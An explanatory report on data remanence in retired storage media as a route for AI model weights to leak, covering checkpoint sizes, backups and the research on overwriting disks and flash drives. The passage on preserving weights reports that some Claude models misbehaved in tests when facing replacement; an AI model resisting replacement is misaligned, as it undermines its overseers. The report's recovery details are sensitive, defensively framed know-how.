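# Retired storage media and data remanence as a way for AI model weights to leak

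## Model weights on storage media, and how those media leave an organization's control

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. They are stored in files that can be copied like any others, on hardware such as hard disks, flash drives, tapes and servers. This hardware wears out or goes out of date within some years, and its owner then sells it, returns it, passes it to another user or destroys it. Data can survive an attempt to erase it, and engineers call what is left data remanence. *A Guide to Understanding Data Remanence in Automated Information Systems* (Goldston, 1991), a handbook for the US Department of Defense, dates awareness of the problem to 1960 at the latest. If an AI developer retires a drive carelessly, the remaining data may include model weights.

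### Why a stolen copy stays stolen

The American research organization RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for a study of how someone might steal the weights of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. RAND focused on the weights because they combine the results of everything the developer paid for. It cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which newer models have long since overtaken. Someone who steals the weights avoids that cost. Running such a model cost far less even then, at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, but may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

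A developer can't revoke a stolen copy of a model's weights the way it can change a leaked password or close a misused account. The copy runs on the thief's own machines, outside the developer's rules and monitoring, and it keeps running after the developer discovers the theft. Training a better model makes the old copy less impressive by comparison but doesn't disable it. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly. The press reports behind that count concern a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. In both cases the files spread online, and neither leak involved an old drive.

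All this applies only to models whose developers keep the weights private. As RAND points out, guarding any particular copy is pointless once the developer has published the weights.

The RAND researchers see the size of frontier weights as some protection, because copying terabytes of data is easier to notice or prevent. This applies mainly to theft over a network, where terabytes of outgoing traffic can set off an alarm. Removing scrapped hardware produces no network traffic, and one data center drive can hold many terabytes.

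### Where the files sit

The main copies usually sit in object storage, a service that a cloud company or the developer may run. It keeps files as labeled objects and spreads them over a large pool of drives, with several layers between a file and the hardware. *Media Sanitization*, a guide from the Storage Networking Industry Association (SNIA), mentions compression, encryption and schemes that spread data redundantly so that nothing is lost if one drive fails. A single drive from such a pool tends to hold pieces of many files and seldom a whole model.

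Drives inside compute servers are more worrying because a single one can hold a large share of a model, or all of it. A training run periodically saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state, and engineers often send them first to a fast drive in the same machine. Servers that answer users' requests also commonly keep the finished weights on a local drive, so that they don't have to fetch terabytes again after a restart.

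Backups hold more copies of the weights, on disk or tape, and someone may have driven them to another site years ago. RAND also warns of copies that nobody tracks, such as one a researcher puts on a separate server to work with. These matter a good deal at retirement, because nobody takes special care over a drive they believe holds test data. The July 2025 draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, the US government's general guidance on erasing storage, assumes that an organization knows where its sensitive information is (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025). It adds that an organization without that knowledge will probably lose control of some of the media.

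Working memory is the smallest part of the problem. A model has to be in memory to run, but ordinary memory chips lose their contents shortly after the power goes off. RAND lists attacks that exploit this brief delay, chiefly to get encryption keys, but the data is gone by the time a server reaches a loading dock. The disk can still hold anything the operating system copied there from memory, as it may do when a program crashes.

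### What deleting a file does

A disk holds an index that records each file's name and where on the disk its contents are stored. When a user deletes a file, the computer normally removes the index entry and marks the space as free, but leaves the contents in place until it needs the space for something else. This is why deleting a huge file takes only a moment, even if writing it took many minutes.

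Goldston warned in 1991 that removing the pointers to a file generally leaves the old information within reach of the system's own diagnostic tools, with no laboratory required. The storage industry still finds it necessary to repeat the warning. SNIA adds that even "secure data deletion" may deal only with the copies a user can currently reach and leave others intact. How much survives depends on what the machine wrote afterwards. If technicians delete a model from a hard disk and unplug the disk the same afternoon, nearly all of it may still be there. (Flash drives handle deletion differently, and can keep either less or more than their users expect.)

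So specialists avoid "delete" and "wipe" and use a stricter vocabulary:

- Data remanence is data that physically remains on a medium after an attempt to delete or erase it.
- Sanitization means making access to data on a medium infeasible for a given level of effort, the wording that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses in its glossary entry *sanitization*.
- To clear a medium is to overwrite or reset every storage location that a user can address, which under NIST's *clear* protects against simple recovery through the drive's ordinary interface.
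- To purge it is to make recovery infeasible even with what NIST calls state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, usually while keeping the device fit for reuse.
- To destroy it is to reach that same protection by physical means that leave the medium unable to store anything again.

A drive is sanitized only "for a given level of effort", so someone has to decide which attacker to plan for. Goldston distinguished a keyboard attack, in which a person searches for leftover data with normal software, from a laboratory attack on the medium itself. From this distinction, Goldston derived the rule that clearing is enough while a medium stays in the same secure surroundings, but a medium about to leave them needs purging. The current edition of the NIST guidelines, which Chandramouli and Hibbard completed in September 2025 to replace a 2014 text, keeps the same grades of sanitization.

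### One drive and its exits

Suppose a developer stores model weights on a flash drive in a new server. For a few years, technicians load successive versions of the model onto the drive, deleting the old files each time. When the drive leaves service, the reason largely determines who gets it next.

A drive may fail early. Under a typical warranty, the manufacturer or server vendor supplies a replacement and expects the faulty drive back, but a dead drive may be unable to carry out an erase command. SNIA advises that physical destruction may then be the only way to be sure the data is gone, yet the vendor may not accept a destroyed drive as a return. Unless its contract lets it keep failed drives, the developer has to choose between getting the warranty replacement and being sure the data is gone.

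A developer that leases a server does not own the drive inside it. At the end of the lease, the whole machine goes back to the lessor, who will want it in working order for the next client. The developer cannot destroy the drive unless the contract allows it. Otherwise, whether the weights can still be recovered depends on how well someone erases the drive before or after collection.

A developer that rents machines from a cloud provider can lose control of a drive that never moves. When the developer gives up a machine, a step known as deprovisioning, the provider assigns the hardware to someone else. Goldston described the same difficulty on the shared computers of 1991, calling it "object reuse". Storage can be cleared when a user gives it up or only when the next user receives it. In the second design, the free space may still contain the previous user's data until then. The old rule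 about secure surroundings fits this case poorly, because the drive stays in the same guarded building and rack while the customer changes.

Resale is the most familiar way for drives to leave an organization's control. The owner sells a drive to a broker, the broker sells to anyone, and the drive ends up on an auction site. The firm Secure Data Recovery bought 100 hard drives at random and recovered data from 35 of them, according to TechRadar's *Millions of deleted files recovered in hard drives purchased online*. Another 34 had no data left to recover. The firm made no serious attempt on the remaining 31, of which 30 were damaged and one was encrypted, so the true share of readable drives may have been higher. One disk held more than 3.1 million of the 5.7 million files recovered. These purchases show that a second-hand buyer can obtain other people's files without special access, but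 they are weak evidence about data centers, whose operators can afford disposal programs that private sellers lack.

Old equipment also goes to recyclers, charities and other departments. Chandramouli and Hibbard included all of these in their draft and asked for extra care even with internal transfers. That seems right for weights, because a drive that moves from a locked-down training cluster to a general test machine is still company property, but many more people can now read it.

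Finally, a drive can leave an organization's control after the owner has ordered it destroyed. Unless the shredder is on site, the drive waits in a bin or cage and then travels by road to a contractor. Careful organizations keep a chain of custody, a record of who held the device at each step, because a drive that disappears on the way to the shredder can otherwise look much like a destroyed one on paper. Rogelberg (2026), in *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*, reported on organized gangs that target shipments of data center equipment, part of what the headline calls a $150 million problem of AI hardware theft. The gangs want valuable equipment, which is presumably new and so contains no weights. But retired hardware travels on the same roads, presumably with less protection because it is worth less as hardware.

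Thieves who steal servers may not care about the data on them. RAND describes robbers who overpowered a guard at a Chicago data center and took server equipment, in the fourth break-in there in two years. Anyone who later bought those machines may have acquired the data by accident.

### Discarded devices in RAND's study

RAND's catalogue of threats to model weights lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories. Discarded storage is not a separate entry, but an appendix covers it under direct access to sensitive systems, within the category of unauthorized physical access. The appendix describes waste disposal as a common point of access, where devices that an organization throws away without wiping or destroying them offer an attacker "an easy and low-risk opportunity".

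This method is "low-risk" compared with other physical attacks. RAND explains that those are usually dangerous for the attacker, because intruders may get caught on the premises and courts often punish physical crime more heavily than online crime. Someone who collects a drive after its owner has given it up avoids most of that danger.

The passage sounds more confident than its evidence warrants. RAND illustrates direct physical access with two incidents, neither of which involved discarded equipment. In one, a mechanic allegedly plugged in a USB device during the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear program. In the other, fake janitors fitted keystroke recorders at a London bank. RAND listed a method if it found real-world use or if its experts vouched for it, but it applied that test to direct physical access as a whole rather than to discarded equipment specifically. It also reports that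 almost 12 percent of more than 20,000 reported US data breaches had some physical element, but cautions that the source may define "physical" differently. The number of those breaches that began with a discarded drive is unknown.

RAND also argues that encryption alone cannot stop an attacker with physical access, because the attacker can plant a device and wait for a legitimate user to type the password. This applies poorly to a drive that has permanently left the organization, since no legitimate user will type its password again. Encryption should therefore protect a retired drive better than a live server, provided the key hasn't left with the drive. A forgotten drive arguably fits equally well under another of RAND's headings, additional and less secure copies of sensitive data, where the failure is losing track of a copy and no intruder is needed.

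### The search for a public case

A brief search of the web and news reports in December 2026 found no public case of anyone recovering a frontier model's weights from a retired drive, tape or server, but this is far from proof that it has never happened. A buyer who found such files would have little reason to announce it, and the developer might never learn of the loss, because nothing on its network would have changed. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

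There may also be no reported cases because recovering weights from retired media is rarely worth the effort. Encrypted weights are useless without the key, drives from large storage pools hold only fragments, and the Meta and Mistral leaks did not require anyone to obtain hardware.

The evidence on leaks from retired media therefore comes from other kinds of data, mostly personal and business files found on second-hand disks. The comparison is physically sound, since a drive stores weights exactly as it stores a spreadsheet. It is less reliable for judging harm, because a tenth of a model's weights may be of little use to anyone, whereas a tenth of a customer list still exposes the customers on it.

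## How checkpoints and backups multiply the copies of a model

Whether a retired drive holds a useful share of a model depends on how and how often the developer saved the model. By the end of a training run, the developer has saved thousands of intermediate states, researchers have made variants of the finished model, and the backup system may have copied some of both.

Meta's Llama 3 is a convenient example because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives storage and failure figures that developers of closed models seldom publish. The largest version has 405 billion parameters (used here to mean weights). Meta released them openly, so nobody has a reason to look for them on a scrapped disk.

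### Why developers save so often

Training at this scale takes thousands of GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic, working in step. If one fails, the whole job may have to restart. Meta used up to 16,000 GPUs, and in one 54-day stretch the job stopped 466 times, or about once every three hours. Meta had planned only 47 of those stops. It attributed about 78 percent of the others to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

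If a training job fails, it can restart from its last checkpoint and lose only the work done since. But frequent checkpoints waste expensive hours if training has to pause while the system writes terabytes to storage, so engineers have worked hard to remove the wait. *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports that saving in the background while training continues, rather than pausing as the older method does, cut total training time by 4 percent for one of Nvidia's Cosmos 3 models and 9 percent for another, with checkpoints every 30 minutes.

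As saving a checkpoint takes fewer resources, developers can do it more often. The Chinese developer DeepSeek typically saved every five minutes on the cluster it described in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024). *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that can save as often as the storage and network allow, and developers set the frequency for each stage of training. Saving every five minutes produces 288 checkpoints a day, and more than 15,000 over 54 days. Presumably nobody keeps them all, but the system has to write each one somewhere.

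### What a checkpoint contains

Resuming training properly requires more than the weights. The optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, also stores numbers. Meta used a common optimizer called AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the recent adjustments computed from the training data and one of their squares. Training systems often also keep a more precise working copy of the weights, at 4 bytes each instead of 2, because many tiny adjustments would otherwise be lost to rounding. A full checkpoint includes all of this.

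For a model the size of the largest Llama 3, the sums are as follows:

| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Size for 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the form used to run the model | 2 | 810 GB |
| Precise working copy of the weights | 4 | 1,620 GB |
| The optimizer's two running averages | 8 | 3,240 GB |
| Total | 14 | 5,670 GB, or about 5.7 TB |

Published figures for a smaller model fit this estimate. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) puts a checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model at 980 GB, or 14 bytes per parameter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives about 840 GB for the same size because it counts only the working copy and the two averages. The 5.7 TB figure for Llama 3 is an estimate, not Meta's own number, and the actual size depends on the precision Meta chose.

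Someone who only wants to run the model can ignore most of a checkpoint, since the optimizer's averages are useful only for further training. They need just the 810 GB of weights, which is not much for a modern disk. *Q2 2026 Drive Stats* (Doyle, 2026) lists the hard disks in service at the cloud storage company Backblaze, the largest of which hold 26 TB. One of these can hold four full checkpoints of this model, or 32 copies of the weights alone. Even the weights of a model ten times as large would fit on it.

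### From the GPUs to the drives

A disk with room for a whole model may never receive one, because a checkpoint starts out in pieces. Meta's model was too large for a single GPU, so its engineers assigned different layers to different GPUs, split individual layers further, and divided the optimizer's data as well. At each checkpoint, every GPU saves only its own part, called a shard. Meta's shards ranged from 1 MB to 4 GB.

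In most of the recent designs, the shards go first into the ordinary memory of the server that houses the GPUs. The Beam system selects what to save and starts the transfer in a short phase between training steps, then does the rest in the background while training continues. *DataStates-LLM* (2026), which covers models of up to 70 billion parameters, used servers that each had four GPUs with shards of 10 to 15 GB. It reserved 80 GB of memory per server, enough for roughly one version of the checkpoint at a time.

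A background process then sends the shards over the network to shared storage. DeepSeek's file system could receive more than 10 GB per second from each server, so a save finished within seconds. Nvidia wrote its shards to object storage. Meta had 7,500 servers with flash drives, with a total capacity of 240 petabytes.

This route bypasses the training server's own drive, which makes fast local drives somewhat less of a concern, at least where developers buffer in memory. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It describes a system that keeps small, frequent checkpoints, which record only what has changed, in the memory of the same server and of other servers, and sends only the large base checkpoints to permanent storage. The system was designed for quick recovery from crashes, but it also reduces the number of copies that reach any drive. The researchers tested it on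 models of up to 40 billion parameters, so it is not evidence of what frontier developers do.

### When old checkpoints go, and why many stay

A developer can't delete each checkpoint as soon as the next one starts, because the new one may be damaged. *BitSnap* (2025) gives an example with four GPUs and a save every 20 steps. At step 100, one GPU fails to copy its part into memory and training restarts. The system discards the broken checkpoint and loads the one from step 80, with another from step 60 still in reserve.

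A checkpoint removed from fast storage may still exist on slower drives. ByteDance uses both flash drives and hard disks for its checkpoints. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) explains that once engineers have evaluated a checkpoint and found nothing wrong with the training, the system moves its files to hard disks to free up the flash. Moving a file between drives means copying it and then deleting the original, so the developer will have to sanitize both sets of hardware.

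Developers also have reasons to keep checkpoints for longer. Meta made its final pretrained model by averaging several checkpoints from the last phase of the run. It then trained the model further in six rounds, partly on people's ratings of its answers, and averaged versions from different experiments along the way, each of which was a complete model. There is little need to delete checkpoints to free space, since 240 petabytes would hold about 42,000 checkpoints of 5.7 TB if none of it were used for training data or spare copies.

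Researchers also make their own copies. RAND asked its experts how likely various attackers were to get closer to a model's weights through "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data". The estimate was over 80 percent for a standard operation by a leading state agency and 20 to 40 percent for an amateur. An amateur's chance was at most 20 percent through direct physical access, the category that includes discarded devices. These figures are rough averages of opinion and assume a company with only basic security. By these estimates, stray copies are still among the easier routes for an unskilled attacker, and RAND recommends that developers either prevent such copies or regularly search for them.

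### What one drive in a shared pool holds

Shared storage splits the shards again through striping, which divides each file into blocks and spreads them over many drives so the drives can work in parallel. If the system spread the 810 GB of weights evenly over 1,000 drives, each would hold 0.81 GB, or 0.1% of the model.

Striping alone would lose part of the file whenever a drive failed, so storage systems add redundancy. The simplest method is replication, which stores every block on several drives. HDFS, the file system that ByteDance uses for checkpoints, keeps three copies of each block by default. In the same example, each drive would then hold about 0.3 percent of the model, and anyone looking for a particular block could find it on any of three drives.

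Erasure coding gives similar protection against data loss in less space. The system might take eight pieces of data, calculate three extra pieces from them, and put all eleven on different drives, so that any eight can restore the original. This takes 37.5 percent more space than the data alone, whereas three full copies take 200 percent more. Erasure coding doesn't encrypt the data. In the usual versions, the eight original pieces are stored unchanged, so a person who reads one of those drives finds an ordinary slice of the file.

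There is little evidence on how much such a slice is worth. A language model passes its calculations through its layers in order (the largest Llama 3 has 126), so a copy with gaps won't run as it is. Someone with most of a model might still save part of the cost of training a replacement, but someone with a thousandth of it almost certainly would not. It is unclear how much of the model they would need to save anything. A fragment may also reveal part of the architecture.

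When a drive in a redundant storage pool fails, the system rebuilds its contents elsewhere, and users may notice nothing. The failed drive is now a surplus copy, so nobody has much reason to keep track of it.

### How many drives fail in a year

Doyle counted 1,498 failures among 354,415 Backblaze hard disks in the second quarter of 2026, an annual rate of 1.73 percent. At that rate, a developer with 10,000 drives would have 173 failures a year, or three to four a week. Backblaze (2026) reported a lower rate of 1.36 percent for all of 2025, which would mean 136 failures a year.

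Failure rates vary widely around the average. One 22 TB disk model, with an average age of about a year and a half, had an annual failure rate of 0.55 percent. For a 10 TB disk model with an average age of more than eight years, the rate was 9.33 percent. A developer that keeps old disks running as an archive should therefore expect a failure rate above the average. These figures cover only hard disks, and flash drives may fail at a different rate. Meta attributed three of its 419 unexpected stops to flash drives in its servers, though a drive can fail without stopping the job.

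Failed drives are probably a minority of those that leave. If the same developer replaces its whole fleet every five years, it also retires about 2,000 drives a year, most of them in working order. The 173 failed drives need more care per drive than these 2,000, because a dead drive may not respond to an erase command. Even if staff deal correctly with 99 percent of the failed drives, they will mishandle one or two a year.

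### Backups and lost tapes

A backup system copies data on a schedule and keeps each copy for a set time, called the retention period. An organization might keep daily backups for a few weeks and yearly ones for many years. Deleting the original does not delete these backups, so a developer that deletes a model in January may still have it on backup media in December. Cloud providers also take time to clear a customer's deleted data from their backups.

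A checkpoint that the next save will replace in five minutes is hardly worth backing up. The obvious candidates are the finished weights and a few important intermediate checkpoints, which are also the copies most worth stealing.

Many organizations still use tape for long-term backups, because it's cheap and a hacker can't reach a cartridge on a shelf. A single drive from a storage pool is fairly harmless because the data is scattered across many drives, but backup software often writes files to tape one after another, so one cartridge can hold a whole model. An LTO-9 cartridge stores 18 TB before compression, enough for 22 copies of the 810 GB. Organizations also move tapes to other sites, since a fire could destroy both the original and a backup in the same building.

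Companies have had backup tapes lost or stolen. In 2005 Time Warner disclosed that the storage firm Iron Mountain had lost 40 of Time Warner's backup tapes in transit, with personal details of about 600,000 current and former employees. In 2011 a thief took backup tapes with data on about 4.9 million patients from the car of an employee of SAIC, a contractor to the US military health system. Both cases are old, and losing a tape doesn't mean that anyone read it. US companies generally have to notify people whose personal data they lose, but a tape with only model weights contains no personal records, so its loss could more easily go undisclosed.

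Encryption would make such a loss far less serious. Even the lowest of RAND's five security levels calls for developers to make a best effort to encrypt stored weights.

### Weights that a company has promised to keep

Some models have no planned date for deleting the last copy. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) commits Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly, as well as models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic explained that some users value particular older models, that researchers can still learn from them, and that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. More speculatively, it suggested that models might have interests of their own. It also wants to be able to bring old models back. Claude Opus 3, retired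 on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

Anthropic calls its promise to preserve model weights a low-cost first step, and the storage itself is surely cheap for an AI company. But the weights will have to outlast the hardware they are on, so staff will need to copy them to new drives or tapes every so often. Each move leaves behind an old set of media with a complete model on it. Suppose a company keeps two archive copies of a model and renews the media every seven years. After 28 years it will have retired eight sets. The earliest sets matter most because the model is still fairly new when they are retired.

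A promise like this also complicates encryption. For its strictest grade, RAND recommends a policy that allows no alternative way to recover a key. A company that followed this advice and then lost its only key would also lose the model. The company therefore has good reason to keep spare keys, but it must then retire the media that hold them as carefully as it retires the archive.

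## What remains on magnetic disks and flash drives after deletion and overwriting

For a developer that retires a couple of thousand drives a year, what erasing software leaves behind depends on whether the drives are hard disks or flash drives. On a working hard disk, writing new data over the old removes nearly all of it, although engineers argued for years about whether a laboratory could recover the overwritten data. On a flash drive, the same software may never reach the old data.

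### How a disk stores a bit

A hard disk stores data in a thin magnetic coating on spinning platters. An electromagnet called the write head passes just above the surface and magnetizes tiny regions along circular tracks in one direction or the other. To read the data, a sensor follows the track and detects where the direction changes. In the simplest scheme, a change stands for a 1 and no change stands for a 0.

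The sensor produces a continuously varying signal, which the drive's electronics round to ones and zeros, discarding small variations. If some of those variations depend on what the track held before, an overwritten disk still contains traces of its old data, and better electronics might detect them.

Researchers had some grounds for this worry. Crawford (2021), in a newsletter on the history of computing, describes Venugopal Veeravalli's 1987 master's thesis, *Detection of Digital Information from Erased Magnetic Disks*. Veeravalli analyzed the signal from a read head and showed that one could reconstruct the contents of an erased disk with some confidence, using a great deal of mathematics.

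### Gutmann's case for many overwrites

In 1996, Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, made famous the idea that old data might survive an overwrite. His paper *Secure Deletion of Data from Magnetic and Solid-State Memory* gave two physical reasons why it might.

Overwriting can leave traces of old data on a magnetic disk, partly because the write head sets the direction of most, but not all, of the magnetic material under it. In Gutmann's illustration, a 1 written over an old 0 produces a signal of about 0.95, and a 1 written over an old 1 produces about 1.05. The drive reads both as 1, but someone who measures the signal more precisely could tell which value was there before.

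Overwriting can also leave traces of old data because the drive's head never returns to exactly the same position. If the new track lies slightly to one side of the old one, a thin strip of the old track survives along the edge. The drive's sensor averages over the whole width of the track, so the strip only adds a little noise. A magnetic force microscope, which maps the magnetization of a surface with a very fine tip, can show the strip separately.

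Gutmann concluded that "each track contains an image of everything ever written to it", with older layers progressively fainter, and that intelligence agencies were practiced at reading these images. He also suspected that the agencies understated the requirements in public erasure guides so that they could keep reading other people's disks. Outsiders could hardly disprove this, which probably helped the belief last.

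Gutmann proposed overwriting a disk 35 times. A drive doesn't write a file's ones and zeros directly, because a long run of ones would crowd the magnetic changes together and a long run of zeros would leave the drive without the changes it needs to keep its timing. Each family of drives therefore translates the data into a code that avoids both problems. A pattern that flips the magnetic material thoroughly under one code may do little under another. Since users might not know which code their drive used, Gutmann included patterns for every common one, plus several passes of random data, even though no single drive needed all 35 passes.

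Many people ran all 35 passes anyway. Kleiman (2005), in *Peter Gutmann data deletion theaory?*, forwarded to a security mailing list a note in which Gutmann complained that people treated the passes as "a kind of voodoo incantation". Gutmann wrote that a few passes of random data are the best anyone can do on a modern drive, and that an attacker is unlikely to recover anything from a recent drive except perhaps one or two earlier layers. He added that even if 10 KB of sensitive data left traces on a disk, an adversary would have almost no chance of finding them among 80 GB of other traces.

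The difficulty of locating data on a disk gives model weights little protection. A 10 KB document is hard to find on a large disk, but a disk from a model archive may contain little except weights, so an attacker could start almost anywhere. Any protection from overwriting must therefore come from the attacker's errors in reading the remaining traces.

### From one bit to a whole file

Daniel Feenberg of the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) looked for anyone who could do what Gutmann described. NBER's *Can Intelligence Agencies Read Overwritten Data?* reports that data recovery firms did not advertise the ability to read overwritten sectors, with one possible exception in Britain that didn't answer an email. An Australian homicide investigator wrote to confirm that even police agencies lacked the technology. An hour's search of websites about the relevant microscopes found no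 laboratory that claimed to have the technology. This is decent evidence about the commercial market but weak evidence about intelligence agencies, which don't advertise.

Craig Wright, Shyaam Sundhar and Dave Kleiman (who had relayed Gutmann's note) investigated the question experimentally in 2008. They overwrote hard disks that held known data, examined the platters with a magnetic force microscope, and checked how often they could correctly identify a bit's earlier value. *Overwriting Hard Drive Data*, Wright's summary for the security training organization SANS, says the project was a response to the widespread belief that one overwrite is not enough. For a used drive, they put the chance of reading one bit correctly at 0.56, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

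This small advantage over chance disappears quickly as the amount of data grows. If each bit is right with probability 0.56, independently of the others, then the chance of getting *n* bits in a row right is 0.56 multiplied by itself *n* times:

- 8 bits: 0.56⁸ ≈ 0.0097, or about once in 103 tries
- 16 bits: 0.56¹⁶ ≈ 0.0000935, or about once in 10,700 tries

Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number. A model with 405 billion weights, the size of the largest Llama 3, would therefore yield about 38 million correct numbers and more than 404.9 billion wrong ones, with no way to tell which are correct. This count slightly understates what is recovered, since a number with only its last bits wrong is still nearly right. It also assumes that errors are independent, and clustered errors would leave more long correct stretches. Neither correction would bring the recovered model close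 to usable.

The experiment used disks made in 2008 or earlier, and it cannot rule out a better method that somebody keeps secret. But changes in disks since then have probably made the attack harder. Manufacturers now pack far more data into the same area, so each magnetic region is smaller and fainter. A 2005 conference paper from the recovery company ActionFront, described in Forensics Wiki's *Recovering overwritten data*, found that manufacturers exploit small differences between individual drives to fit more data on each. This makes it much harder to develop one recovery method that works on many drives.

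NIST had already accepted a single overwrite before Wright's team published. *More on the recoverability of overwritten data* quotes the agency's 2006 guidelines, which say one pass adequately protects ATA disks (those using the command family common to most ordinary disks of the time) made after 2001 against both keyboard and laboratory attack. The page also prints a letter from a reader who failed to recover anything from a disk after one pass of zeros. Stronger evidence came in 2011, when Wei, Grupp and colleagues wrote in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* that they had worked closely with several government agencies and knew of no public demonstration of bulk recovery from an overwritten hard disk, though they allowed that someone might have done it in secret.

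So for a healthy modern disk, one complete overwrite should be enough to protect model weights from anyone whose methods are publicly known.

### What an overwrite misses on a disk

Overwriting a disk completely is difficult because no disk lets the computer write to every part of its surface. When a sector (the smallest unit that a disk reads or writes) becomes unreliable, the drive stops using it and redirects its address to a spare sector, which receives all later writes. The retired sector keeps whatever it held, and ordinary erasing software cannot reach it. Diesburg (2016), in *Ghosts of Deletions Past*, notes that a user may not be able to see what these sectors contain without forensic work on the hardware.

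Retired sectors expose very little of a model's weights. If a disk has retired 1,000 sectors of 4 KB each, they hold about 4 MB, or 0.0005 percent of an 810 GB model. The same sectors would matter more if the disk had stored encryption keys, since a common type of key is only 32 bytes long and a single sector could hold more than a hundred.

Dead disks are a far greater risk because the owner can't overwrite them or send them an erase command. If the electronics fail or the heads can't move, someone who repairs or replaces the broken part can read the platters as well as before, unless the owner encrypted the data in advance.

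A more ordinary obstacle is that overwriting takes a long time. At a steady 250 MB per second, one pass over a 26 TB disk takes about 29 hours. If the power goes off or a technician stops the job after 20 hours, nearly a third of the disk still contains its old data. Running 35 passes at the same speed would take about six weeks, and the disk would be more likely to fail before the job finished.

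### How a flash drive moves data around

A flash drive stores data as electric charge rather than on a magnetic surface. Each tiny cell on a chip holds one or more bits. Insulation around the cell traps the charge, so it stays when the power is off. In the simplest kind of cell, trapped charge stands for 0 and its absence for 1.

A flash drive writes one page at a time, which Diesburg puts at 2 to 8 KB, and writing can only turn ones into zeros. To turn zeros back into ones, the drive has to erase an entire block, which Wei and colleagues found contains 64 to 256 pages in typical chips. Erasing can take more than ten times as long as writing, and each cell withstands only about 10,000 to a million erasures, according to Diesburg.

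If the drive had to erase a block for every small change, it would be slow and would soon wear out. Manufacturers avoid this with firmware called the flash translation layer. The computer addresses the drive by logical blocks, which are numbered locations much like those on a hard disk, and the translation layer keeps a table that matches each number to a physical place on the chips. Suppose the computer overwrites logical block 500:

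1. The translation layer writes the new data to an empty page somewhere else on the chips.
2. It updates the table so that block 500 points to the new page.
3. It marks the old page as invalid but leaves the data there.
4. Some time later, when empty pages run low, it picks a flash block with many invalid pages, copies the valid ones elsewhere and erases the whole block. Engineers call this step garbage collection.

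On a flash drive, overwritten data stays on the chip until the drive erases it. A computer that reads block 500 gets only the new data, but someone who removes the chips and reads them directly can find both the old and the new. Software that overwrites a file seven times to scrub it may fill seven sets of new pages and leave the original where it was.

Wear leveling and the replacement of worn-out blocks also leave old data on the drive. In wear leveling, the translation layer moves data to spread erasures evenly over the chips, so that some cells don't wear out long before others. Wei and colleagues put 1,000 small files on a flash drive, took it apart and found as many as 16 old copies of some of them. When a flash block wears out, the drive replaces it with a reserve block, just as a hard disk replaces a bad sector. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues point out in *Investigation of Data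 Deletion Vulnerabilities in NAND Flash Memory Based Storage* (2020) that the data in the worn-out block remains.

Moving data around like this requires spare room, so manufacturers build in more flash than the computer can address, which is called over-provisioning. The drives that Wei and colleagues tested had between 6 and 25 percent more flash than their advertised capacity. On a 15 TB drive, 6 percent is 900 GB, which is more than the 810 GB of weights in the largest Llama 3 model. The spare area won't necessarily hold an intact copy of a model, because it contains a shifting mixture of invalid and empty pages that the drive constantly reuses. But after a user has overwritten every logical block once, a considerable amount of old data may remain where the computer can't read it.

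### What TRIM changes

The translation layer does not track files, so when the computer drops a deleted file from its index, the layer still treats the contents as valid data and even copies them to fresh pages when it clears a block. To avoid this unnecessary copying, the storage industry introduced TRIM, a command from the computer to the drive that identifies logical blocks the computer no longer needs.

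TRIM often makes deletion more thorough on flash than on a hard disk, because it lets the drive erase the old pages in the background even if nobody writes anything new. But it guarantees very little. Diesburg explains that the command exists for speed and lets the drive collect the unwanted pages later. Wei and colleagues wrote that it has no reliable effect on data security.

If technicians delete a model from a flash drive with TRIM on and leave the server running for a month, the drive will probably have erased most of the old pages, particularly if the server wrote other large files in that time. If they remove the drive a minute after the deletion, it may not have had time to erase much, and it cannot continue without power.

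Garg and colleagues deleted files from 8 and 16 GB USB media with the ordinary commands of Windows and Linux, then recovered all of them using software alone, without opening the devices. This result applies to cheap media with simple controllers. Fewer files would probably have been recoverable from a data center drive with TRIM enabled. The experiment shows that deletion from a flash device may work no differently than deletion from an old hard disk.

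Garg and colleagues also discuss charge that remains in a cell after erasure. They cite earlier work showing that cells that had once held data could be distinguished from unused ones even after a hundred erasures. But knowing that a cell was used does not reveal what the file contained, and modern drives store several bits per cell with very narrow differences in charge. For now, the readable copies that the translation layer leaves behind are the more serious problem.

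### The 2011 tests of flash drives

Wei and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego tested whether techniques for erasing hard disks also work on flash drives. They filled drives with recognizable patterns, applied an erasing technique, then took the drives apart and read the chips directly, bypassing the translation layer. They built the hardware for $1,000 and estimated that a simpler version would cost as little as $200. A moderately skilled hobbyist could therefore read leftover data from an unencrypted flash drive, whereas reading the magnetic traces that worried Gutmann required a microscope.

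The researchers first tested the erase commands that manufacturers build into drives. Eight of the 12 drives in the sample supported the ATA command for erasing the whole drive. One of the eight encrypted its contents, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the command had worked. Only four of the other seven erased their data reliably.

Two of the three drives that failed had a bug that made them erase only the first logical block unless someone had recently reset the firmware, but they correctly reported that the command had failed. The third reported success but had erased nothing, and a computer could still open its file system. A data center that checks only error messages would have caught the first two drives but released the third.

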